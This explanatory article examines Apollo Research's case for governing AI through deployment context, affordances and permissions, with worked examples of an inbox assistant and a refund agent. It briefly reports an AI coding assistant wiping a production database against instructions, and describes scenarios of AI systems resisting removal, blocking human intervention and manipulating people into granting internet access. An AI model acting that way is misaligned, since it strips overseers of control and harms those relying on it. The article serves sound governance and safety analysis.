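# Intrinsic and extrinsic risk factors in AI safety governance: the case for regulating deployment settings under uncertainty

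## What intrinsic and extrinsic risk factors are

The harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system might do depends partly on the system and partly on its surroundings. *Intrinsic* risk factors are properties of the system: its capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). *Extrinsic* risk factors are features of the setting: the deployment context (where people use the system, and for what), affordances (what it can reach) and permissions (what it may do with what it reaches). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide the factors this way in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI models and works on AI governance.

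Different organisations often control the two groups of factors. A rule about intrinsic factors applies mainly to the developer, the company that trains the model. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, largely controls the extrinsic factors. It may be a bank or a ministry that has never trained a model.

### The five factors in one case

All five factors are present in an AI assistant that manages an office worker's email by summarising incoming messages, drafting replies and sending them. Stix and colleagues also use an inbox assistant as their worked example.

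A *capability* is a behaviour that the system can perform under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and every resource the task needs. The assistant's capabilities probably extend far beyond office mail, because it uses a general-purpose model. It may be able to write software, or to imitate the user's manager well enough to fool a colleague, even if nobody has asked it to do either.

A *propensity* is a behaviour that the system tends to show under real conditions of use, with ordinary prompts and the usual safety measures in place. An assistant that could imitate the manager may never do so. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model that was capable of producing harmful content but usually refused to. It still produced such content for users who "jailbroke" it by finding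 prompts that got around its training. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats capability and propensity as separate things to measure, and adds that the less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more it has to rely on testing capability. Propensity varies with those conditions, so it is not purely intrinsic.

The *deployment context* combines the system's intended use with the environment in which people use it. An assistant working in an inbox full of newsletters and party invitations has a different deployment context from the same assistant working in an inbox whose contents could endanger someone's life if leaked. The intended use also matters. Stix and colleagues contrast a military system that only transcribes archival documents with one that helps to select targets. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) stresses that deployment also changes what there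 is to assess, because it connects a model to live accounts, real tools and real users.

An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity available to the system for affecting the world. In the Playbook's version of the case, the assistant starts with four: infrastructure for sending and receiving email, read access to the calendar, internet access, and access to the user's files. The field does not use the term consistently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which takes the term from a 1991 work by Gaver, counts an agent's components and design as affordances but the execution of code as a capability, whereas Stix and colleagues count the means to run code as an affordance.

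A *permission* is an authorisation to use a capability through an available affordance. The inbox assistant's proposed permissions are to read and send emails, download attachments and delete messages. One mail connection could make all of these actions possible, so the list of permissions has to specify which ones the assistant may take.

Suppose that the assistant sends a confidential contract to the wrong client. It had the capability to find and attach the file, and a propensity to attach files without checking who would read them. Its affordances included access to the whole file system, and it had permission to send mail without approval. The context was an office whose files could do damage if leaked. Changing any one of these factors might have prevented the leak or made it trivial. The office could have blocked access to a folder the same afternoon, while changing the model's habits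 would mostly have been up to its developer.

### How an affordance differs from a permission

Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse because they tend to come together in everyday use. Stix and colleagues distinguish them with the example of a social media site. A system may be connected to the site, and so able to read posts, without having permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but be unable to do so until someone connects it to the site. To publish a post as its operators intend, the system needs both.

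The dependence is not quite symmetrical. A system without the connection cannot post at all, but one that has the connection and lacks only the permission may still be able to post if the prohibition exists only as an instruction. The Playbook cites a coding assistant that wiped an entire production (live) database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The assistant still had the affordance, and evidently no technical barrier enforced the instructions. Stix and colleagues describe a permission both as what a system has authority to do and as what its developers enable it to do. This leaves some room for confusion, because an instruction can withhold authority without disabling anything.

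*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is stricter. It defines *K* as the set of actions that an agent can technically produce, given its model, tools, credentials and environment, *R* as the role that its instructions assign to it, and *A* as the ceiling of authority declared by its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Neither *K* nor *R* can raise *A*. If a language model with the role of research analyst has a tool that can place orders, having the tool does not authorise it to place them. The model may still construct an order and request its execution, because a prompt that describes a role influences behaviour but does not enforce a boundary. *K* is broader than capability in the Playbook's sense because it includes the tools and credentials that Stix and colleagues would count as affordances.

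### The causal chain

The emphasis on affordances predates the Playbook. It appears in a paper by Sharkey and colleagues, which Apollo Research posted in November 2023 and reissued as a preprint, without peer review, in January 2024. Charlotte Stix is an author of both the paper and the Playbook. The paper is about auditing, in which it includes both tests of a system and checks that a company has followed the rules. To decide what auditors should examine, it starts from the effects AI systems have on the world and works backwards through the causes.

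The chain begins with governance and institutions, meaning the laws, standards, norms and commercial incentives under which people decide how to train, secure and release a system. Developers choose the data, algorithms and amount of computation for training. Learning turns these into the model's internal structure, which consists of the algorithms the model runs on its inputs. That structure gives rise to the model's capabilities and propensities. The people who design the deployment decide who gets access to which functions, and when. Security determines whether thieves, or conceivably the system itself, can obtain access that nobody meant to give. Deployment and security together largely determine the affordances. Capabilities, propensities and affordances then produce behaviour, which has effects. For the inbox assistant, the chain might run from a company's policy on AI tools, through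 a developer's choice of training data and an administrator's choice of settings, to a message in a client's inbox.

Sharkey and colleagues attach five kinds of audit to the chain: audits of governance, training design, security, deployment, and the system itself, through evaluations. The chain has no separate link for permissions. The closest equivalent is a guardrail that makes a system request human permission before it spends money or runs code, and the paper classes guardrails under affordances. The Playbook introduced permissions as a separate category.

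The 2023 paper distinguishes three kinds of capability to show what affordances do. A system's *absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, which is close to what the Playbook means by capability. Its *contextual* capabilities are what it could do now, with the affordances it has. Its *reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with more affordances that it is able to obtain. A trained model in storage that nobody is running has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but not the contextual capability. In the paper's example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it could find a calculator, so the addition is within its reachable capabilities.

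The same scheme applies to the inbox assistant. Without an internet connection, it cannot browse the web, however good it would be at browsing. But browsing is reachable if the assistant can ask its user for a connection in writing and the user is likely to agree. Sharkey and colleagues describe a more worrying version, in which a very capable system can communicate only through a single terminal and manipulates the researchers at the other end into giving it internet access.

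When people add an affordance, a system's absolute capabilities stay the same, but its contextual and reachable capabilities grow. The system can therefore become more dangerous without any retraining, and an evaluator who tested it before the change may have tested a much less dangerous system. This is the main reason Sharkey and colleagues single out affordances, which they call "more direct causes of risk". They also criticize earlier auditing frameworks for relying on the distinction between training and deployment, which they think matters for risk only because it roughly tracks affordances. They think the distinction can mislead, because a model that learns "online", from live interaction with an environment, may have dangerous affordances before its formal deployment. The concept of affordances also groups several decisions that might otherwise look unrelated, such as how many people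 can use a system, whether its developer publishes the model's parameters, and which software tools it can operate.

They therefore recommend an audit of any proposed change to a system's affordances, including a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. Developers would widen access in stages, first to trusted evaluators and finally to the public, with an audit before each stage. If the office gave its assistant access to a shared drive, or offered the same assistant to customers, either step would call for a new audit even though the model had not changed.

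Sharkey and colleagues make a conceptual argument. They offer no data on how much harm comes from affordances rather than capabilities, and they say openly that they put safety ahead of cost and political viability. Read literally, their recommendation would cover many minor changes, since every new plugin adds an affordance. They address this in part by asking for auditing in proportion to a system's capabilities and affordances. That is sensible, but an auditor then needs some estimate of what the system can do to decide how much auditing it requires.

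### Loss of control

Stix and colleagues distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic factors with one risk in mind, *loss of control*, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system and serious harm follows. The first part of that definition follows the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and on a literal reading it would cover the wiped database. The International AI Safety Report, a multinational expert review, sets a higher bar by requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and judged 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their losses in dollars. They then distinguished three degrees. *Deviation* covers harm that people can contain easily, with losses below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a 2011 United States government risk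 assessment. The database belongs here, and the Playbook does not count Deviation as loss of control proper. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this class, including one in which an AI security system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and total, and the remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction. The boundaries are rough, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They use the same dollar estimate for a scenario's severity and for its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), so their graph cannot distinguish a severe but brief disaster from a milder, longer one.

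### Who needs the distinction

These terms are most useful to legislators who must write rules before the science is settled, and several already face that task. California has enacted Senate Bill 53, which lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. In the United States Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that the European Code requires providers of the most powerful models to always assess.

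Such an assessment leads directly to intrinsic factors. The law firm BCLP lists, among the sources of risk in the Code, capabilities such as evading human oversight and propensities such as misalignment with human intent. But researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would be enough for loss of control, or at what level, so Stix and colleagues urge policymakers to start with the extrinsic factors. A legislator who wants to limit the inbox assistant's propensity to deceive has to name a test for deception and a passing mark, but neither is needed to require that a person approve each message before it leaves the office.

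## The case for acting on deployment settings first

Most work on preventing loss of control starts with the AI system. Researchers try to identify the capabilities and propensities that could cause it, so that developers can test for them and add safeguards when a test comes back positive. Stix and colleagues would have policymakers start with the deployment setting instead, and their case goes roughly like this:

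1. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities a system would need in order to cause loss of control.
2. Where they do agree on a capability, they disagree about the component skills that make it up.
3. They do not know at what level a capability becomes dangerous.
4. They have no accepted method for capabilities that compound, so that several together do what none could do alone.
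5. A working set of rules based on capabilities would need answers on all four points.
6. Deployment context, affordances and permissions also affect the risk, and policymakers can limit them without having those answers.
7. Policymakers who want to act today should therefore act on the deployment setting.

### Why capabilities are hard to write rules about

Stix and colleagues compare the European Code of Practice with the International AI Safety Report to show that researchers disagree about which capabilities matter. Both documents list deception, AI research and development, situational awareness (a system's understanding of its own situation and limits), and autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, the ability to spread and keep running without human help). The Safety Report also lists agent capabilities, scheming, persuasion, offensive cyber skills, theory of mind and general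 research ability. The Code adds power-seeking and resistance to goal changes, which Stix and colleagues would call behaviours rather than capabilities.

This comparison is fairly weak evidence of disagreement, because a longer list does not contradict a shorter one and the two groups of drafters may have stopped at different points. But a legislator needs to know which of these items are necessary for a system to cause loss of control, and merging the lists would not show this.

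Researchers disagree about whether the risk from autonomous replication and adaptation strictly requires self-replication, the component skill by which a system copies itself onto other machines. If it does, a regulator could clear a model of this whole class of risk by showing that it cannot copy itself. Otherwise, a model that fails every copying test could still do the damage from the servers where its developer already runs it.

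The categories of risk also keep changing. Deceptive alignment is when a system pretends to share its overseers' aims until it has enough power to stop. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind grouped it with other risks of deception and persuasion, but by 2025 they were treating it as a separate research area with its own subcategories. A statute that had copied the earlier scheme would have been outdated by then.

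Several developers have set thresholds for capabilities that plausibly bear on loss of control, but the thresholds measure different things. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's first threshold in the same area was that people had used the model to speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate.

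A model could cross either of these thresholds without crossing the other. If computing power limits research more than a shortage of junior staff, a model might replace every entry-level researcher at Anthropic and barely change the pace of the field. Another model might speed up the whole field by doing one slow step very well, yet be unable to do anyone's whole job. Read literally, Google DeepMind's wording also describes something that has already happened, which makes it a poor early warning. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control, so a legislator who adopted one would still have to explain how automating a junior researcher's job relates to humans losing the ability to shut a system down.

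When the Playbook came out in November 2025, experts did seem to agree that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to cause loss of control. One can know that a system is below a threshold without knowing where the threshold is. But that knowledge is of little use for writing a lasting rule, because each new model has to be assessed again.

Capabilities can also compound, which makes all of this harder. Developers usually set thresholds for one capability at a time, but a system that is only fairly good at deceiving people and fairly good at breaking into computers might fall below both thresholds and still carry out an intrusion that nobody notices. The two documents list ten capabilities between them, not counting the Code's behaviours. The ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. For each pair, a regulator would need to know which combinations of levels are dangerous,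 and a single number cannot express that. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on how to approach the problem.

All of this concerns what to test for. Even if everyone agreed on that, the tests might still give inaccurate results.

The argument's reach depends heavily on the claim that capability-based rules need all of these answers first, which Stix and colleagues assert more than they defend. A regulator who does not know the exact level at which something becomes dangerous can still pick a cautious figure and revise it later, and people who favour capability thresholds can reply that this is what they are proposing. The disagreements that Stix and colleagues describe are real, but they show that such a figure would be partly arbitrary, not that it would be unusable.

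### What the Playbook does and does not claim

Stix and colleagues write that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal", and that improving the understanding of both is fundamental. They call their own approach "complementary". The summary that accompanies Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a capabilities-first approach as "not yet sufficiently mature" to support systematic governance. The claim is about what to do first, while the science develops, and it does not support repealing existing capability rules.

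The proposal is also meant for the present and near future. Stix and colleagues expect the limits to come under pressure later, as broad access becomes more profitable and systems get better at evading restrictions. Even for the near term, they say only that their approach "largely" sidesteps questions about capability. For example, they advise policymakers to account for future systems that can persuade poorly informed users to grant more access, and nobody can judge how urgent that is without some idea of how persuasive the systems are.

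Stix and colleagues argue that limiting the deployment setting reduces risk because of how affordances work. A system without access to cloud accounts and credentials, for example, cannot use them to allocate computing resources to itself or escalate its own privileges. They expect that limiting affordances and permissions will, all else being equal, have a demonstrable effect on the risk, severity and persistence of harm. That seems likely, but they report no experiment or other data to demonstrate it. They also decline to estimate the probability of loss of control.

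### Reducing a loss of unknown probability

A sceptic might object that researchers have not agreed on which affordances lead to loss of control either, so if a lack of consensus is a reason not to regulate capabilities, it is also a reason not to regulate internet access.

The best argument for acting on deployment settings first is that limiting the setting can reduce harm even when no one knows how likely the system is to misbehave. Stix and colleagues come close to this argument, without making it formally, when they discuss high-stakes deployments, where a malfunction would do severe harm and could spread faster than people can respond. They point out that a malfunction in such a setting has worse consequences but is not necessarily more likely. The setting mostly affects how severe a failure is, rather than how likely it is.

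Suppose a system misbehaves on any given day with probability *p*, causing a loss of at most *L*. If every misbehaviour causes the maximum loss, the expected daily loss is *p* × *L*. A rule that lowers the maximum loss to *M* lowers the expected loss to *p* × *M*, a reduction by a factor of *L*/*M*. Because *p* cancels out, a regulator can calculate this factor without knowing *p*.

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The payment system limits the agent to 500 refunds a day, of £50 each, so it can lose at most £25,000 a day. With full access to the shop's bank account, it could lose £4 million. Nobody knows how likely the agent is to go badly wrong on a given day, and the shop's best guess is between one in a million and one in a hundred.

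| | Most the agent can lose in a day | Expected daily loss if *p* is one in a million | Expected daily loss if *p* is one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the refund limit | £25,000 | 2.5 pence | £250 |
| With full account access | £4 million | £4 | £40,000 |

The shop's estimates of *p* span a factor of 10,000, and no test it could run this week would narrow that range much. But the limit makes the expected loss 160 times smaller at every point in the range. It also reduces the worst-case loss from £4 million, which would put most shops out of business, to £25,000, which many could survive. The owner knows this without estimating any probability. If anything, the table understates the benefit, since it uses the same *p* in both rows, and an agent with access to the whole account probably has more ways to go wrong.

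A lower maximum loss therefore means a lower expected loss for any given chance of misbehaviour, but the limit is worth having only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose the shop has to pay staff £100 a day to handle the payments that the agent can no longer make. The limit saves *p* × £3,975,000 a day, which exceeds £100 only if *p* is above about one in 40,000. That figure is well inside the range of values that the shop cannot narrow down, so the owner still needs an estimate of *p*. If the limit cost only £2 a day, it would pay for itself across the whole range, since the smallest possible saving is just under £4 a day.

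The argument is therefore strongest when the limit removes access that the system did not need. An agent that only issues small refunds loses nothing when the shop keeps it out of the main account, which is presumably why the Playbook's advice on affordances begins by asking whether the task requires them. The argument is weaker when limits prevent useful work, or when the remaining loss would still be intolerable. Suppose an agent that helps run a power grid could cause a national blackout, and removing all the access it does not need would reduce the worst case to a regional one. That reduction would not settle whether to deploy the agent.

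The most important remaining assumption is that *L* does not depend on what the system is able to do. The figure of £25,000 is correct only if the agent cannot issue a 501st refund, raise its own limit, find the password to the main account or persuade a manager to lift the restriction. If the limit is just an instruction in the agent's prompt, the maximum loss is still £4 million. A limit enforced by a technical barrier outside the system is much better, and for a system of modest ability it is reasonable to treat £25,000 as fixed. For a very capable system, the assumption may fail. The shop would then have to estimate the agent's capabilities to know *L*, and the argument was supposed to make that kind of estimate unnecessary.

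The figure also has to include every kind of harm. A refund agent that writes to customers might leak their addresses, and a cap on refunds would not limit that harm.

### Other routes to a similar conclusion

Others besides Apollo want to shift attention away from the model, some for quite different reasons. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies the context in which people will use a model.

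Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to click on a link. The text is ordinary. The web page behind the link makes the email malicious, and the model writes the email without access to that page. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor think much the same is true of biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, and of disinformation, where a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context separately.

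Stix and colleagues want to wait for a better science of capabilities. If researchers agreed tomorrow on the right list of capabilities and the right thresholds, Apollo's reason for putting the deployment setting first would largely disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason would remain, because the model would still lack the information that separates a marketing email from a phishing email, and testing the model on its own cannot supply that information.

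Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend different measures from Apollo. In a case of misuse, the attacker may well be the deployer, and a criminal running a phishing campaign will not restrict his own agent's permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. These defences are outside the model, but they are not limits on a deployment in Apollo's sense.

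They say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents, so it lends only modest support to a proposal about loss of control. They also allow exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but objects to any blanket rule, on the grounds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment. Apollo's "complementary" strategy is compatible with that reply.

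In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor come much closer to Apollo's subject. They describe loss of control as happening in two steps. Growing capabilities give AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change their environment, and that power then leads to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they try to make powerful systems safe by aligning them with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring that much power. Power in this sense is close to what the Playbook calls affordances and permissions, and several of their suggested controls would fit easily into Apollo's framework, including least privilege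 (giving a system only the access its task requires), automatic circuit breakers, and designs that make a system's actions reversible. They are less keen on having a person approve every action, because they think that the person usually ends up approving actions without real scrutiny, or that a less safe competitor wins. This is a problem for the office in the earlier example that wanted someone to approve each message from its inbox assistant.

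They also argue from uncertainty, and go further than Apollo does. They say a forecaster can estimate a probability properly only with a record of similar past events, as car insurers have, or an exact model of the process, as poker players have. Forecasters of catastrophic AI risk have neither, and people's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that policymakers should not base decisions on such numbers, and should prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They call the general strategy *resilience*, and part of it is acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

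This objection doesn't affect the refund calculation, which works for any value of *p*. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the *consequences* of AI policies are also very uncertain, even whether a policy will help or harm. The shop owner can look up the maximum loss on a settings page, while nobody has a comparable figure for an AI system that helps run a country's electricity supply. So in the cases that worry Apollo most, policymakers may know that a limit reduces *L* but not by how much.

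The two groups disagree more than their shared support for least privilege might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. They expect organisations to try systems out in less critical roles before trusting them with important ones, and they expect market forces and ordinary safety regulation to prevent most accidents. Part of their confidence in control comes from a prediction, made in April 2025, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, the assumption that *L* does not depend on ability is weaker than they suppose. They also leave military AI out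 of their analysis, although Stix and colleagues consider it a high-stakes setting.

They do worry that one agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and they propose keeping control of AI spread across many organisations. The refund example is also vulnerable to this kind of concentration. If 10,000 shops used the same agent and it failed in all of them on the same day, the total loss would be £250 million even though each shop's loss stayed within its limit.

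Mulligan, Marda and Wang (2026), writing for the same institute in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, want policymakers to start with a harm that people could suffer and trace it back through the technology, organisations and people that together produce it. They criticise what they call "if-then" reasoning, in which an evaluator first finds a dangerous capability in a model and then works out how it might hurt someone. Their example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. Officials focused on the broken levee and built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Mulligan and colleagues consider model evaluations necessary but insufficient. They also say they find many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, so the two essays should not count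 as fully independent support for the same conclusion.

An example from Mulligan and colleagues supports Apollo's claim that policymakers can act on deployment now. The United States government tells its agencies to assess AI by use case, the specific situation in which an agency uses a system. The Biden administration issued this guidance in 2024, and the Trump administration reissued it in 2025. Officials can evidently write rules about uses without first agreeing on a capability threshold, and those rules can survive a change of administration. Mulligan and colleagues offer no evidence that the guidance has reduced harm.

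Some of their remedies, however, apply to the model itself. For sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent, they support removing such images from training data and testing models to prevent them from producing more, alongside action by payment companies, search engines and the courts. They choose where to intervene by asking who has the expertise, independence and practical ability to prevent the harm, and for some harms that includes the developer.

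Mulligan and colleagues are also much less willing than Apollo to rely on the organisations involved. Like Apollo, they want deployers to assess the risks of their own specific uses. But they argue that companies lack the independence to monitor themselves and tend to interpret new duties to suit their existing routines. They therefore want regulators to require, or at least encourage, companies to bring in outside experts and representatives of the people affected. In the refund example, the shop decides which access its agent needs and also profits when the agent can do more.

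## How deployment context, affordances and permissions would be limited

The refund shop's case was easy because its agent did one job and the payment system could apply a cap in pounds. For deployments that are harder to define, Stix and colleagues propose a procedure called the DAP framework, after deployment context, affordances and permissions. An organisation planning to use an AI system reviews the setting, then decides which affordances the system will get and what the system may do with each. It repeats these steps at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when it switches to a more capable model. Stix and colleagues describe the measures as initial and high-level, and warn that the checklist in their appendix is not comprehensive.

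### Deciding whether a deployment is high-stakes

The organisation first asks whether the environment and intended use together are high-stakes. Stix and colleagues give two criteria and seem to require both. The first is that people can reasonably expect a malfunction there to do severe damage. The second is that the setting has features, such as great complexity and little time to respond, that make a malfunction more likely to set off a rapid and unavoidable chain of failures. For the second criterion, they cite sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about accidents in high-risk technologies.

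If both criteria have to hold, they exclude many deployments. Software that bids for online advertising can go wrong thousands of times a minute, but its errors mostly waste money. An AI system that helps to draft a national building code could contribute to many deaths, but engineers would have years to spot the mistake. Neither deployment would be high-stakes. A system that balances supply and demand on a power grid would be, because a blackout can spread across a region before the operators work out the cause.

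Stix and colleagues propose three classes of high-stakes deployment: critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. Their literature review offers little support for this list. Of the 12 scenarios they could put a price on, two take place in critical infrastructure. In one, the security system locks out administrators, and in the other, AI systems that run electricity grids impose increasingly long blackouts and eventually block human intervention. Two more involve the military. In one, an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, which leads to an arms race in Southeast Asia. The other, which the appendix classifies under human extinction rather than conflict, ends with an AI system releasing biological weapons. Three of these four scenarios come from a single 2025 work by Kalra and Boudreaux.

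No scenario supports including AI research and development. Stix and colleagues instead justify it by pointing to the economic and strategic incentives to automate such work, and to the concern that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that capabilities grow explosively.

The infrastructure and military classes have better support outside the scenarios. Governments already single out infrastructure whose failure would be debilitating, and United States Army guidance calls the Army's operations inherently dangerous. People learned this from blackouts and wars that had nothing to do with AI. So the list is probably reasonable as far as it goes. The larger worry is what it might omit, because 28 of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios were removed when the underlying literature did not describe their outcomes in enough detail to estimate their cost.

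The classes also need boundaries. The European Union's main cybersecurity directive counts space and public administration among its highly critical sectors. The American list of critical infrastructure leaves out some of the European sectors but includes dams and the defence industry, so a deployer would need to know which list applies. For AI research, Stix and colleagues call the whole environment high-stakes, which fits poorly with their view that the use also matters. They do not consider an AI system that transcribes archives for an army high-stakes just because of where it is used. By the same reasoning, a system that books meeting rooms at an AI company should not count either, though one that writes training code for the company's next model plausibly should.

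The method handles one of the 12 scenarios poorly. In a 2023 story by Critch and Russell, much of the population uses an AI tool to help with email. People slowly become more anxious about writing to each other and quicker to take offence, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues assume that this would add one percentage point to the rate of anxiety disorders among American adults. They estimate the medical cost at $6.32 billion a year, enough to make this a case of Bounded loss of control. But hardly any of the inboxes would be high-stakes, and the harm builds up too slowly to meet the escalation criterion, so an organisation could review its own email assistant conscientiously and never see the problem.

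### Looking for failures that spread

Whether or not a deployment is high-stakes, the organisation next looks for ways a failure could spread to connected systems, including those that don't use AI. Stix and colleagues suggest doing this through threat modelling (working out in advance how things might go wrong) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make them go wrong). If a failure could spread, the organisation considers which affordances and permissions it could reduce to contain it.

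Under the checklist, the organisation assumes that the system will fail. The failure may be *misalignment*, in which the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a *pure malfunction*, an error with no such goal behind it. In one pure malfunction involving GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, users asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" and a model explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was too rare for the model to have learned it properly. The review team follows the same reasoning as the refund shop, but does not have to estimate *p*, the probability of failure. It works out what the system could do with the access it has. For the power grid, the team might ask which hospitals and water pumps would lose electricity if the system cut off the wrong district, and whether operators could still reach the controls.

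The checklist calls for a threat model of "all plausible failures", but the framework also cites Perrow, who argued that serious accidents in complex systems with tightly connected parts come from interactions that designers did not foresee and perhaps could not have foreseen. If he is right, the review will be least complete for high-stakes deployments. It would still be worth doing because it would catch the obvious cascades, but a clean result should not be very reassuring.

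Some deployments should not go ahead at all. Stix and colleagues would reject a use if loss of control would have "critical and absolute consequences", regardless of the benefits and safeguards, and they give direct control of nuclear weapons as an example. This is the framework's only unconditional prohibition, and it appears in a footnote without further examples or a procedure for adding any. For every other deployment, the deployer uses the checklist to judge whether the remaining risks outweigh the benefits. Leaving that judgement to the deployer is fine for an office inbox but much less satisfactory for a power grid, where most of the people harmed by a cascading failure would not work for the deployer.

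### Deciding what access the system gets

Stix and colleagues then give three pieces of guidance for each affordance:

- Consider whether the task requires it.
- Consider every action it could enable and the possible bad consequences, then use permissions to narrow it as far as feasible.
- Allow for the possibility that a future, more advanced system will manipulate poorly informed users into granting further affordances.

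The guidance for each permission is similar:

- Restrict it to the minimum the task requires.
- Weigh the benefits and risks of reduced human oversight against the benefits and risks of the wider permission.
- Allow for the possibility that a very capable system will manipulate users into granting further permissions.

Oversight matters most when a permission covers many different actions. A system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing, so in practice nobody is supervising it.

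The demand for the minimum again applies least privilege, a long-established principle in computer security. Stix and colleagues take it from the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, and from Google. For example, a payroll clerk's account can open salary records but not the company's source code. This limits the damage that a thief with the clerk's password, or a clerk with a grudge, can do. The company doesn't have to predict whether either threat will arise, which makes the principle attractive for AI systems whose propensities nobody understands well.

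Least privilege works best when the task is narrow. A payroll clerk does roughly the same things every month, whereas people often want an AI agent because it can handle jobs they have not thought of yet. The organisation has to define the agent's task before it can say what the task requires. If the definition is as vague as "help with whatever comes up", least privilege permits nearly everything and loses most of its benefit.

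Researchers do not yet know which affordances and permissions are strictly necessary for various high-stakes uses of AI, and Stix and colleagues list this as an open question. A grid operator following the framework would therefore know to grant only necessary access, but not what that access is. The operator's own engineers may well be able to work it out because they know the grid, but a legislator writing one rule for every grid would find it harder.

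Working out "every action" that an affordance enables is realistic only for some affordances. Read access to a calendar enables one action, whose consequences are fairly easy to list. A web browser lets the system do almost anything a person can do online. For an affordance that broad, an organisation would do better to list the actions it will allow and block the rest.

The procedure still depends partly on judgements about capabilities. Under the checklist, an organisation considers which undesirable behaviours an affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities", and whether the system is capable enough to manipulate its users into giving it more access. It then plans its safeguards as though the system could manipulate users, so it does not have to measure persuasion. An organisation could treat other capabilities the same way and assume that the system can do anything its access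 would permit, but this would lead to tight limits even on weak systems.

### One inbox, from first review to final settings

Suppose the office from the earlier examples reviews its inbox assistant as Stix and colleagues recommend. The assistant starts with all the affordances and permissions listed for it earlier.

The office first considers what passes through the inbox, a company account where some messages contain client contracts. A leak would be embarrassing and perhaps costly, but would not endanger anyone's life. The office then checks whether other systems act on the assistant's messages. If an ordering system automatically bought whatever an email requested, a mistake could spread quickly. In this office, a person reads every message before acting on it, so the worst knock-on effects are misplaced messages and unwanted meetings. The office decides the deployment is not high-stakes.

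The next step is to determine which access the task requires. Stix and colleagues conclude that the assistant needs neither internet access nor permission to delete messages. It can answer mail without the internet because the user can supply any information it needs and the contact list contains the addresses. It can tidy the inbox by archiving messages, which the user can still recover, rather than deleting them.

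The remaining access has a use, so the office looks for ways to narrow it. Stix and colleagues offer alternatives for several items without choosing between them. The table shows one consistent set of choices.

| Access | Risk | Final setting |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Unneeded for the task, with many possible harms | Removed |
| Deleting messages | The user cannot recover them | Archiving only |
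| Reading messages | The assistant repeats one correspondent's information to another | Current email thread only |
| Sending messages | The assistant sends something confidential | A person approves each message and its attachments |
| User's files | The assistant attaches the wrong file | One folder, which only the user can fill |
| Calendar | The assistant reveals private appointments | Free and busy times only |
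| Downloading attachments | Malware infects the computer | Not allowed |
| Asking the user for more access | The user agrees without thinking it through | Not allowed |

Stix and colleagues also suggest limiting downloads to less risky file types, such as PDFs, and restricting file size. PDFs can carry malware too, so an office that can manage without downloads should probably block them all. They think the risk of manipulation is likely to be low if the assistant cannot request more access.

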